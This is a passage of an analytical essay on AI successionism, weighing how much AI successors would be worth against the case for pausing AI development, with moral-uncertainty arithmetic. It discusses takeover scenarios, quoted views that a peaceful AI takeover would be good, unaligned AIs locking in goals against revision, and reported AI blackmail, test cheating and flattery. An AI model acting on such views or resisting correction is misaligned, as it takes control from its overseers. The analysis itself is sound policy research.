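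They also consider technologies that governments have held back. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no good substitute. They accept human cloning as a real exception, but point out that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. One reader objected that countries have fewer nuclear weapons now than at the height of the Cold War and have managed not to use them, so it seems possible to steer technology to some extent.

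Even if the history is right, it doesn't count against a pause, because a pause is a delay, and Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. Inevitability would matter only if the chance of a takeover were also fixed, so that extra years of safety research made no difference. The reader who raised the fall in nuclear weapons also pointed out that a moving car can stop by braking gently or by hitting a wall, and that the difference matters greatly to the people inside.

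Using inevitability to support acceleration also creates a tension. If one company can bring full automation forward by a few years, it is hard to see why governments couldn't delay it by a few. The Cosmos Institute complains that the argument excuses people who choose to accelerate technologies with harmful effects.

At the end of the essay, Barnett and his co-founders also argue that full automation is desirable, because it could bring abundance, much longer lives, less pain and a greater capacity for joy. These are all benefits to people, so this part of the argument also holds when *s* is 0, provided that people still exist and can enjoy them. Barnett and his co-founders don't estimate the chance that this condition will fail. The only drawback they discuss is that human labour would lose its importance.

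### When "unlikely" turns into "acceptable"

In the small model, the expected long-run loss from takeover is *p*(1 − *s*), the chance of a takeover multiplied by how much it would destroy. If *p* is 10 per cent and *s* is 0, the loss is 0.1. Someone could reduce it to 0.01 by showing either that *p* is only 1 per cent or that *s* is 0.9, and to 0.001 by showing both. This is legitimate if each claim has its own evidence, but it is a mistake to argue at length that takeover is unlikely and then also treat it as acceptable without separate evidence.

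Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, mostly avoid this mistake. They are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence alien goals and that it would kill everyone. The Mechanize founders have three main objections:

- The bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, is recognisably human.
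- Evolution could shape human brains only through a small genome, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so developers should get much closer to what they aim for.
- AI will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable, which gives developers time to find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes.

None of these objections depends on what AI successors would be worth. They challenge the claim that doom is nearly certain, but the case for a pause doesn't need that claim, so a person could accept almost everything in the essay and still want a pause. On Bostrom's arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a two-year pause if *s* were 0.

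One sentence in the essay is more ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are "morally similar to humans". If "morally similar" only means that the AIs behave as well as people do, the reply is a point about safety. But Barnett and colleagues also say that enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else easily, so behaving like a human doesn't rule out a takeover. If they mean that a takeover by such AIs would be acceptable, they need a high *s*. The rest of the essay would be just as strong without this sentence.

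Barnett has stated his moral view plainly elsewhere, writing in 2023 that a peaceful AI takeover "would be good". He has since explained that he thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for humans to transfer power willingly through legal and economic processes. He considers a violent takeover unlikely and hopes his work will help bring about a peaceful one.

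The Mechanize essays do not argue that an outcome is acceptable because it is unlikely, since they apply the two words to different events. Readers could still wrongly conclude, from evidence that AIs won't attack us, that we should be glad to hand them the world. *You Better Mechanize* attributes the decision to start the company partly to the founders' "not minding outcomes I very much mind", along with their beliefs that human-level AI is far off and that its problems will be easy to solve.

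### Kulveit's critique and Barnett's reply

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, which is uncomfortable. Believing that AI is a worthy heir to humanity relieves this discomfort and even lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects people to form this idea by combining familiar beliefs, such as that humans are cruel, that AIs are our children and that progress can't be stopped.

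His most useful point for weighing a pause is in the appendix. He writes that successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, but rely on a different claim, that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

The defensible claim requires only one possible AI with an *s* of 1 or more, while the other requires the AIs most likely to take over to have an *s* of about 1 on average. Christiano accepts the first claim but not the second. He described an unaligned AI that he would be happy to hand the world to, but put the average *s* at about 0.25.

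A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* defended the weaker claim, arguing that many forms of succession are obviously bad but that it is illegitimate to rule them all out now. Kulveit also allows that some future version of humanity might want to hand over control, but he thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and together. The commenter and Kulveit could both support a pause.

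Kulveit was harsher about the Mechanize founders. When *The future of AI is already written* appeared, he called it an example of smart people doing evil things while their minds invent reasons why they are heroes. He complained that they promised medical cures but avoided saying what humans would do in a fully automated economy or what their moral views were. As he understood it, at least one of them believed AIs matter morally simply because they have goals, which would make almost any AI an acceptable successor.

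Kulveit also quoted a scenario that Barnett had described two years earlier. In it, people retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and hand real power to AIs while keeping the titles. The AIs' values drift, and eventually they stop listening to people. Barnett had called this outcome very bad but hoped that people could use AI to foresee and avoid it. Kulveit thought that by 2025 Barnett had forgotten his own reasons for thinking the outcome avoidable.

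Barnett replied that his views had changed on some questions, but that Kulveit was inferring too much from one comment. He said people hear "AI takeover" and imagine a violent revolution, but the term can also describe AIs that gain legal rights and get hired to run society. He admitted that he had worded his earlier comment badly by not distinguishing the two. He favored accelerating AI because he thought medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives, and he didn't think a pause would make violence much less likely.

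That reason passes the test with *s* at 0 if he is right about what a pause would do. But his earlier scenario, which he still considers the most likely way for things to go wrong, begins with people willingly giving up power. A peaceful transfer could therefore be the first stage of the outcome he called very bad. If a pause could help people avoid that transfer or arrange it better, he needs the further premise that the transfer would be good anyway.

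A reader in the discussion asked about AIs that broke no laws but bought up so much farmland that people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad if many people died, but thought the economy would be so rich that dividends, welfare, charity and jobs reserved for humans could support everyone. The reader doubted that people would still have the bargaining power to insist on that support.

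The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several ideologies as examples. Another reader suspected that many successionists never feel the fear Kulveit describes, because they have always assumed that progress is good.

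One reader pointed out that Mechanize's founders seemed to hold similar views well before they started the company, so they probably didn't adopt them to justify their jobs. Even if they had, that wouldn't make the views false. Kulveit's distinction between the two claims is much stronger than his account of motives, because anyone can check the distinction against what a person has written.

### How common the view is

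The only figures for how many AI developers are successionists come from Andrew Critch's personal impressions. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive.

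These were not a random sample. Critch also included people who would accept extinction for reasons unrelated to the worth of AI, such as selfishness, short-sightedness or anger at humanity, so his range doesn't show how many developers put *s* near 1. It also leaves out anyone who would give AI control but wants humans to survive.

Other accounts agree that successionists are a minority but disagree about how much they matter. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that several influential people in AI were indifferent to whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that they didn't. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun did not think this belief was common in the AI labs. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who also thinks that few people hold the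 view but that they are very influential.

Vox denies that successionism is a fringe view, noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. One researcher there, from a major AI company, said he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since the organisers also invited Brad Carson, who wanted AI to remain a tool.

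AI safety researchers may be more open to succession than their public arguments suggest. *Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression that a large fraction of them would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. This evidence is only anecdotal, and it concerns a much better AI than the one they expect by default.

The surveys are larger but ask different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Among the 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. These estimates don't measure whether respondents would welcome or dread that outcome.

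An audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question. The wording and date differed, but part of the gap probably arose because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Estimating the number of successionists from the people one meets at a symposium introduces the same selection bias.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers the views of more than 500 AI researchers on whether machines can have experiences. Whether they can affects what a successor might be worth, but someone who expects machines to be conscious may still want humans to run the world.

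The closest evidence on the American public is a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In it, 47.9 per cent of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 72.4 per cent agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. Most people who expect extinction presumably don't welcome it, but the survey included no question about this. 57.2 per cent thought humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5 per cent must have believed both this and that AI is likely to cause extinction, perhaps because they expected people to use AI to destroy one another.

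Of the participants, 50.4 per cent said that we must respect the personhood of a language model that develops the capacity to suffer. This suggests that many people would care about such an AI's welfare, but most of them might be appalled at leaving the planet to it.

A better survey would ask separately about losing control and going extinct, since many people might accept one and not the other. It would also separate two claims that Kulveit thinks successionists confuse, by asking whether replacement would be acceptable if the AIs had lives at least as good as ours, and whether people expect the AIs that companies are now building to have such lives.

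## How doubt about successor value should count in policy

Published estimates of the successor value, *s*, mostly fall between 0 and 0.7, and the people who made them admit that they are guesses. Carrying on as before is also a decision, so a government deciding on a pause can't wait for a better figure. It needs a method for choosing a policy while *s* is uncertain.

### Averaging the possibilities

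The simplest method is to average the possible values of *s*, weighting each by its probability. Suppose AI successors are equally likely to be worth nothing or as much as us. In the small model, the benefit of preventing a takeover is proportional to 1 − *s*, so a pause has half the long-run benefit it would have if AI successors were certain to be worthless. For a one-percentage-point cut in risk and a billion-year future, the longest pause worth having falls from 11 million years to about 5 million.

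The benefit vanishes only if the average value of *s* is about 1. Someone who is at all unsure about *s* could therefore argue against delay on these grounds only if they thought AI successors might be better than us, by enough to balance the chance that they would be worse. For example, if they thought there was a 50% chance that *s* is 0, they would also have to think there was a 50% chance that it is 2.

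However, doubt does not always favour caution. On MacAskill's low estimate of what humans will achieve, *s* could reach 10. A 10 per cent chance of that and a 90 per cent chance that *s* is 0 give an average of 1. Someone could therefore think AI successors will probably be worthless and still see no long-run benefit in keeping them from power. Adding a 5 per cent chance that *s* is −10 would lower the average to 0.5. The average can depend mostly on outcomes that hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

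The average should also give more weight to the takeovers that a pause would prevent. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, but a pause would lower the risk by 1.5 points if the AIs are worthless and by only half a point if they are better than us. The pause is then as valuable as if *s* were 0.5, although the plain average is 1. A pause might lower the risk unevenly like this if careless developers were more likely both to lose control and to build AIs with poor values.

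### Whether our ignorance is symmetrical

In the 2025 discussion of his argument, Barnett said that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than ours. Since we have little information either way, he thought we should suspend judgement until we have more evidence.

That may be reasonable as a belief, but a government still has to choose. It could act as if the average were 1, though so precise an estimate is hard to justify for someone who claims to know nothing. Or it could leave out the distant future, as Barnett does. He relies on the effects he thinks we can predict, mainly those on people alive today.

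Doubt about whether AI successors would be worth more or less than us can seem evenly balanced and still give different averages. If they are equally likely to be worth half as much as us or one and a half times as much, their average value equals ours. If they are equally likely to be worth half as much or twice as much, it is 1.25 times ours.

Barnett also warned against a "knife's edge", where 51 per cent confidence is enough to commit to a pause and every small change in the evidence reverses the policy. The small model behaves like this. With a 51 per cent chance that *s* is 0 and a 49 per cent chance that it is 2, a pause of about 200,000 years is worthwhile to lower the risk by one percentage point. Swapping the two probabilities makes preventing a takeover harmful. Nobody can judge such odds to within a couple of points, so there is good reason to distrust the calculation. This sensitivity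 is a weaker objection to a two-year pause, because a government could look at the evidence again afterwards.

Philosophers call the wider problem cluelessness, meaning that we have no basis for judging the long-run effects of what we do. In 2000 James Lenman pointed out that someone who spares a stranger's life may have spared the ancestor of a tyrant born many generations later. Almost any action could have enormous consequences that nobody could foresee, which makes it hard to judge actions by their consequences.

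Hilary Greaves later distinguished simple cluelessness from a complex kind. In simple cases, we have no more reason to expect unforeseen good than unforeseen harm, so the possibilities cancel out. In complex cases, we have particular reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, so we can't assume they cancel. A pause would change which people meet and which children they have, which is a simple case. The worth of AI successors looks like a complex one. For example, Greenblatt's argument that value comes from people deliberately creating it lowers *s*, while Barnett's doubts about human altruism raise it.

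One response is to use a range instead of a single average. If every average from 0.5 to 1.5 seems reasonable, the long-run calculation is inconclusive, and the decision can rest on the interests of people alive now. That is close to Barnett's approach. But if the reasonable averages run from 0.1 to 0.8, they all support preventing a takeover, so the exact figure matters much less. Most published guesses fall in the lower range.

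### Whether the effects of a pause fade

Barnett has another reason to set the distant future aside. He thinks the effects of a pause will probably "wash out", leaving the world of a million years from now much the same on average whether or not we paused. A footnote in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* explains how someone who cares about the long run could reach the same conclusions as a near-termist. If we can't reliably influence the distant future, we should do what helps in the near term, perhaps hoping that the values we encourage now will last.

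He compares AI with housing policy, where experts with plenty of data still disagree about effects twenty or thirty years away. He adds that nobody would accept a terrible war because a calculation promised benefits over the next billion years. He therefore asks supporters of delay to show that it would permanently improve the future, rather than postpone a transition to AI control that is coming anyway.

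That standard is too strict for someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic, because a small chance of a permanent effect would be enough to justify a pause. Suppose *s* is 0 and a two-year pause lowers takeover risk by one percentage point. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that preventing a takeover now prevents it permanently is at least one in five million.

But Barnett's doubt is powerful if human control is bound to end. If humans had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, preventing a takeover today would preserve human control for an average of 100 more years, not a billion. Lowering the risk of a takeover today by one percentage point would then gain one year of human control in expectation. The lives that might be lost during a ten-year pause could easily outweigh that year.

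Housing policy is also an unusual comparison because a later government can change it. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a critic argued that extinction is one of the few events whose distant effects we can predict, because if everyone in a country dies, they will still be gone centuries later. We can predict that there would be no humans, but not what AIs would do in their place, so the value of the change still depends on *s*.

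### The two-envelopes problem

Averaging *s* can also go wrong because *s* is a ratio. Suppose an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth a tenth as much as a human-directed one or ten times as much. The average of 0.1 and 10 is 5.05, so the AI-run future seems about five times better. But if we use the AI-run future as the unit instead, the same calculation makes the human-directed future seem about five times better, which contradicts the first result.

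The problem is named after an old puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, an average of 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, the researcher Brian Tomasik traces the moral version of the two envelopes problem to a discussion about small brains. In 2009 someone called DanielLC pointed out to him that an argument for caring about insects also worked in reverse. The argument was that insects might matter as much as humans, and far more is at stake if they do, so we should act as if they do. But humans might also matter vastly more than insects, which by the same logic is a reason to concentrate on humans. Carl Shulman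 suggested the comparison with the two envelopes in 2013.

Tomasik thinks that if our doubt is about facts, we can solve the problem by comparing amounts instead of ratios. The table gives three situations, in arbitrary units of value, in which the AI-run future is equally likely to be worth a tenth as much as the human one or ten times as much.

| What we are unsure about | Human and AI values if *s* is 0.1 | Human and AI values if *s* is 10 | Average human value | Average AI value |
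|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI-run future | 10 and 1 | 10 and 100 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Only the human-directed future | 100 and 10 | 1 and 10 | 50.5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The ratios are the same in every row, but the better choice changes. Averaging *s* earlier was therefore valid only because the small model fixes the value of the human-directed future at 1. If we are also unsure about that value, we should divide the average value of the AI-run future by the average value of the human-directed one.

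This matters for the disagreement between Greenblatt and Barnett about how generous humans would be. In the earlier example, *s* was about 0.09 if humans devoted a tenth of their computing power to creating good lives, and about 0.91 if they devoted only a thousandth. If both are equally likely, the average of the two ratios is 0.5. But the generous case should count for more, because the human-directed future is about ten times more valuable in it. Comparing the average values of the two futures gives an *s* of about 0.17, which makes preventing a takeover considerably more important than an *s* of 0.5 would.

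Doubt about morality is harder because different moral views may have no unit in common. Tomasik gives the example of Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian might give his happiness 10 points and his suffering −1. Someone who cares more about suffering might think it outweighs his happiness ten to one. We could write this second view as 10 and −100, or as 0.1 and −1, since the ratio is the same. With equal probability on the two views, Jim's life is bad on average if we use 10 and −100, but good if we use 0.1 and −1. The choice of scale could likewise make an AI civilisation that contains some suffering look better or worse than ours.

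*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* describes Tomasik's conclusion that the numbers in a moral theory express trade-offs within that theory and mean nothing outside it. One proposed remedy is to measure every view in units of human experience, the only kind we know directly. One reader of the piece asked whether a sentient alien would object to that choice. With an AI successor, the objection is quite serious. In the example above, we would start from our own experience and conclude that AIs should have the future, while the AIs would start from theirs and conclude that humans should.

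Another remedy is the zero-one rule, which gives the best option in each moral view a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, so neither view can outweigh the other just because somebody wrote it with bigger numbers. But the rule doesn't work for theories with no best or worst outcome. Tomasik also points out that it tends to favour selfishness, because it is much easier to get close to the best possible life for yourself than to the best possible outcome for every animal on Earth.

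### Choosing between moral views

Suppose a government is considering Barnett's ten-year pause, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point but causes a net loss of 600 million existing lives because medical advances arrive later. It could also choose a limited pause that exempts medical AI, lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points and causes a net loss of 100 million lives. If humans stay in control, another trillion people will live. The table shows the gain or loss in millions of lives compared with not pausing, ignoring the small loss from settling space later. The credences (degrees of belief) and the figures for the limited pause are invented.

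| Moral view | Credence | Limited pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 50% | −100 | −600 |
| Everyone counts, and *s* is 0 | 30% | +5,900 | +9,400 |
| Everyone counts, and *s* is 1 | 20% | −100 | −600 |

The government could follow the view it finds most plausible, and so not pause. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this rule depends on how we divide up the views. Suppose officials notice that the view that counts only people alive now comes in two slightly different versions, and give each a credence of 25 per cent. The view on which *s* is 0 is now the most plausible single view, so under this rule they should pause for ten years, although nobody has changed their mind about anything important.

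Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because not pausing has a 70 per cent chance of being right however we divide the views. But this rule ignores how much is at stake, so a 51 per cent chance of a trivial benefit would outweigh a 49 per cent chance of a disaster.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness whenever we can compare the stakes across theories. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. We estimate it under each theory, multiply by our credence in that theory, and add up the results. They argue that we already treat uncertain facts this way, and that treating uncertain moral claims differently would be arbitrary. In the example, the limited pause scores 1,700 million lives and the ten-year pause 2,400 million. By this rule, the government should choose the ten-year pause, even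 though it is 70 per cent confident in views on which that pause is a terrible mistake.

This calculation assumes that an existing life is worth the same amount on all three views. That seems fair here, but many moral views are harder to compare. When no comparison is possible, MacAskill and colleagues adjust the theories' scores for the options so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. The limited pause is then the best option, as it is under the zero-one rule, although none of the three views ranks it first.

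That can be a strength. In one of their examples, Susan doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are each perfectly fine under one answer and extremely wrong under the other. The third is slightly wrong either way, and seems the sensible choice. A limited pause is a similar hedge for people unsure whether future lives, or AI lives, count.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rules which avoid comparing theories can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse, by every theory they take seriously, than making the opposite choice each time. Something similar could happen if officials reconsidered a pause every year. They might start it for the sake of future generations, then abandon it for the sake of today's patients before anyone had made AI safer. Both groups would have been better off if the pause had never started, so a government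 needs to consider the whole sequence in advance.

Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility and the delegates bargain. In the example, 70 of 100 delegates would oppose any pause if it were the only issue. But the 30 who think AI successors would be worthless care far more about this vote than about most others, so they might agree to spend much more on ageing research in return for a limited pause, a deal that a real government could also make.

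Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now. He explained that this view might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, and he wanted to know what it implies. A critic replied that the choice of moral view practically determined his answer, and that the paper often reads like general advice. On Bostrom's own account, his results show what one caucus should ask for, and a government would still have to consider the others.

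Barnett combines the views less formally, giving substantial weight both to people alive today and to everyone who might ever live. He finds a clear case for speed on the first view and only a weak, uncertain case for delay on the second, so he favours speed. This reasoning could make sense in a parliament, because delegates who aren't sure what they want may trade their votes away. It works less well if we multiply stakes by credence, because an uncertain benefit still counts in proportion to its probability. In the example above, a 30 per cent credence in one view was enough to outweigh everything else.

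### When the stakes are astronomical

That example assumed only a trillion future humans. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans implies about 3 × 10²⁹ over a billion years. With that many lives at stake, a credence of less than one in a billion billion in the view that everyone counts and *s* is 0 would be enough to justify the ten-year pause. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because our choice then depends on a theory we are almost certain is false.

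MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does a little harm. Doug is 99 per cent sure that he should lie. But he has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, and 1 per cent of infinity is still infinite, so it seems he must let the ten people die.

Giving such theories no credence would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held them. Accepting the result doesn't help either, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and the calculation then has no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution in either case.

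The usual proposal is to limit how much value a theory can assign to anything. Suppose the government in the example counted the gain on one view as at most ten times the loss on the others. It would then need a credence of at least one in eleven that everyone counts and *s* is 0 before choosing the ten-year pause. This threshold seems much more reasonable than one in a billion billion, but the limit of ten is arbitrary. Limits also have odd effects near the maximum, where saving another billion lives might add almost no value.

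Limiting how much weight astronomical stakes get also weakens the arguments for speed that depend on them. Someone who dismisses a small chance of saving 10²⁹ lives can't consistently oppose a pause on the grounds that each second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives.

### Keeping the choice open

Christiano's main reason for preferring an aligned AI doesn't depend on much of this arithmetic. He thought that even if we could build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, we should first build an aligned one that leaves us in control. We could then keep thinking about whether to hand over control, and do so later if that turned out to be right. If the unaligned AI took over and we had misjudged it, we could not take control back.

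This option has value even if the average of *s* is 1. Suppose AI successors are equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A takeover now is worth 1 on average, the same as a human-directed future with no handover. But if humans kept control, learned which kind of successor they had, and handed over only to a good one, the future would be worth 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5. Even if humans recognised and handed over to a good successor only one time in ten, and never handed over to a bad one, the average would be 1.05. In the billion-year model, that small improvement would justify a pause of nearly half a million years for a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk.

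A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* used this argument to suggest that even total utilitarians should support alignment work, and perhaps a pause. Barnett objected that the argument gives human values a special status. He doesn't regard delay as neutral, since the next generation would replace us anyway.

He is right that people who die during a pause can't get back their chance at a longer life. But the next generation could still decide to hand over to AI, while people displaced in a takeover could not decide to return. His reply therefore adds a loss to weigh against pausing, but it doesn't remove the difference Christiano pointed out.

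Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about what humans would choose. If people would spend nearly everything on their own consumption and never seriously consider whether to hand over control, keeping them in charge preserves nothing of value to a utilitarian. Barnett accepted that the option is worth having only if humanity broadly shares your outlook and chooses reasonably. The commenter agreed but expected people to make much better choices than Barnett did.

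In the example where *s* is 0 or 2, let *h* be the chance that humans would hand over to a good successor, and *m* the chance that they would mistakenly hand over to a worthless one. Keeping humans in control is worth 1 + (*h* − *m*)/2, so the option has value only if *h* is greater than *m*. Companies that can design AIs to seem sympathetic might make *m* quite large. A pause would add more to the option's value if people used it to learn how to tell good successors from worthless ones.

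One reader of a related discussion asked why an unaligned AI would leave fewer options open than an aligned one, since it could also keep thinking about what was worth doing after it took over. Someone replied that an AI with more or less random goals would probably lock them in, because letting anyone revise its goals would make it less likely to achieve them. Some AIs might be more open-minded, and willingness to reconsider seems a good sign in a possible successor. But we would be relying on the AI to choose well, and we couldn't take the choice back from it.

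### What officials count

Governments mostly avoid these questions by limiting who counts. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, US agencies should focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, but President Trump ordered its return in 2025. An AI is neither a citizen nor a resident, so officials who follow the guidance in effect set *s* at 0, giving no weight to the happiness of an AI civilisation.

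They also discount future benefits, usually at rates of 3 and 7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing an endless future is worth about a third of a year, so the astronomical numbers disappear whatever *s* is.

Protecting current citizens can still justify costly policies. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 3.4 million Americans in expectation. Agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the benefit would be over $34 trillion, roughly the country's annual output. The analysis would also have to include Americans who might die because a pause delayed new medicines.

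It is less clear whether this practice reflects what people want. When Bostrom pointed out that governments spend mostly on current citizens, his critic replied that they also plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all of us lived happily until we died. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. People may care about later generations, but far less than Bostrom's arithmetic would require.

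When nobody can measure a benefit, analysts following Circular A-4 work out how large it would have to be to change the result, so that readers can judge whether it is that large. The same method would work for *s*, and the table applies it to a ten-year pause in which 680 million people die. The table counts everyone in the world and every future person equally, and assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive.

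| People still to be born if humans stay in control | The pause saves lives if *s* is below (risk falls by 1 point) | The pause saves lives if *s* is below (risk falls by 3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | −1 | 0.52 |
| 100 billion | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 1 trillion | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Suppose an official thinks *s* is between 0.2 and 0.7. In four of the six cases, every value in that range gives the same answer, so the official doesn't need to settle on a figure and would do better to study how much a pause would lower the risk. The answer depends on the value of AI successors only in the other two cases, where the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.52. A range that included values above 1 would leave more cases open, and anyone who used one would have to justify including those values.

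Publishing the range would also make it harder to change assumptions halfway through an argument. A company that counted trillions of happy digital minds among the benefits of developing AI quickly would have to use the same value for those minds when it estimated the harm from a takeover.

Officials could choose a number to get the result they wanted, or readers could mistake a guess for a measurement. The public and its representatives, not an agency's economists, should also decide whether the welfare of AIs counts at all. An agency could leave that decision to them by reporting the result with *s* at 0, as its rules imply, and showing how high *s* would have to be to reverse it.
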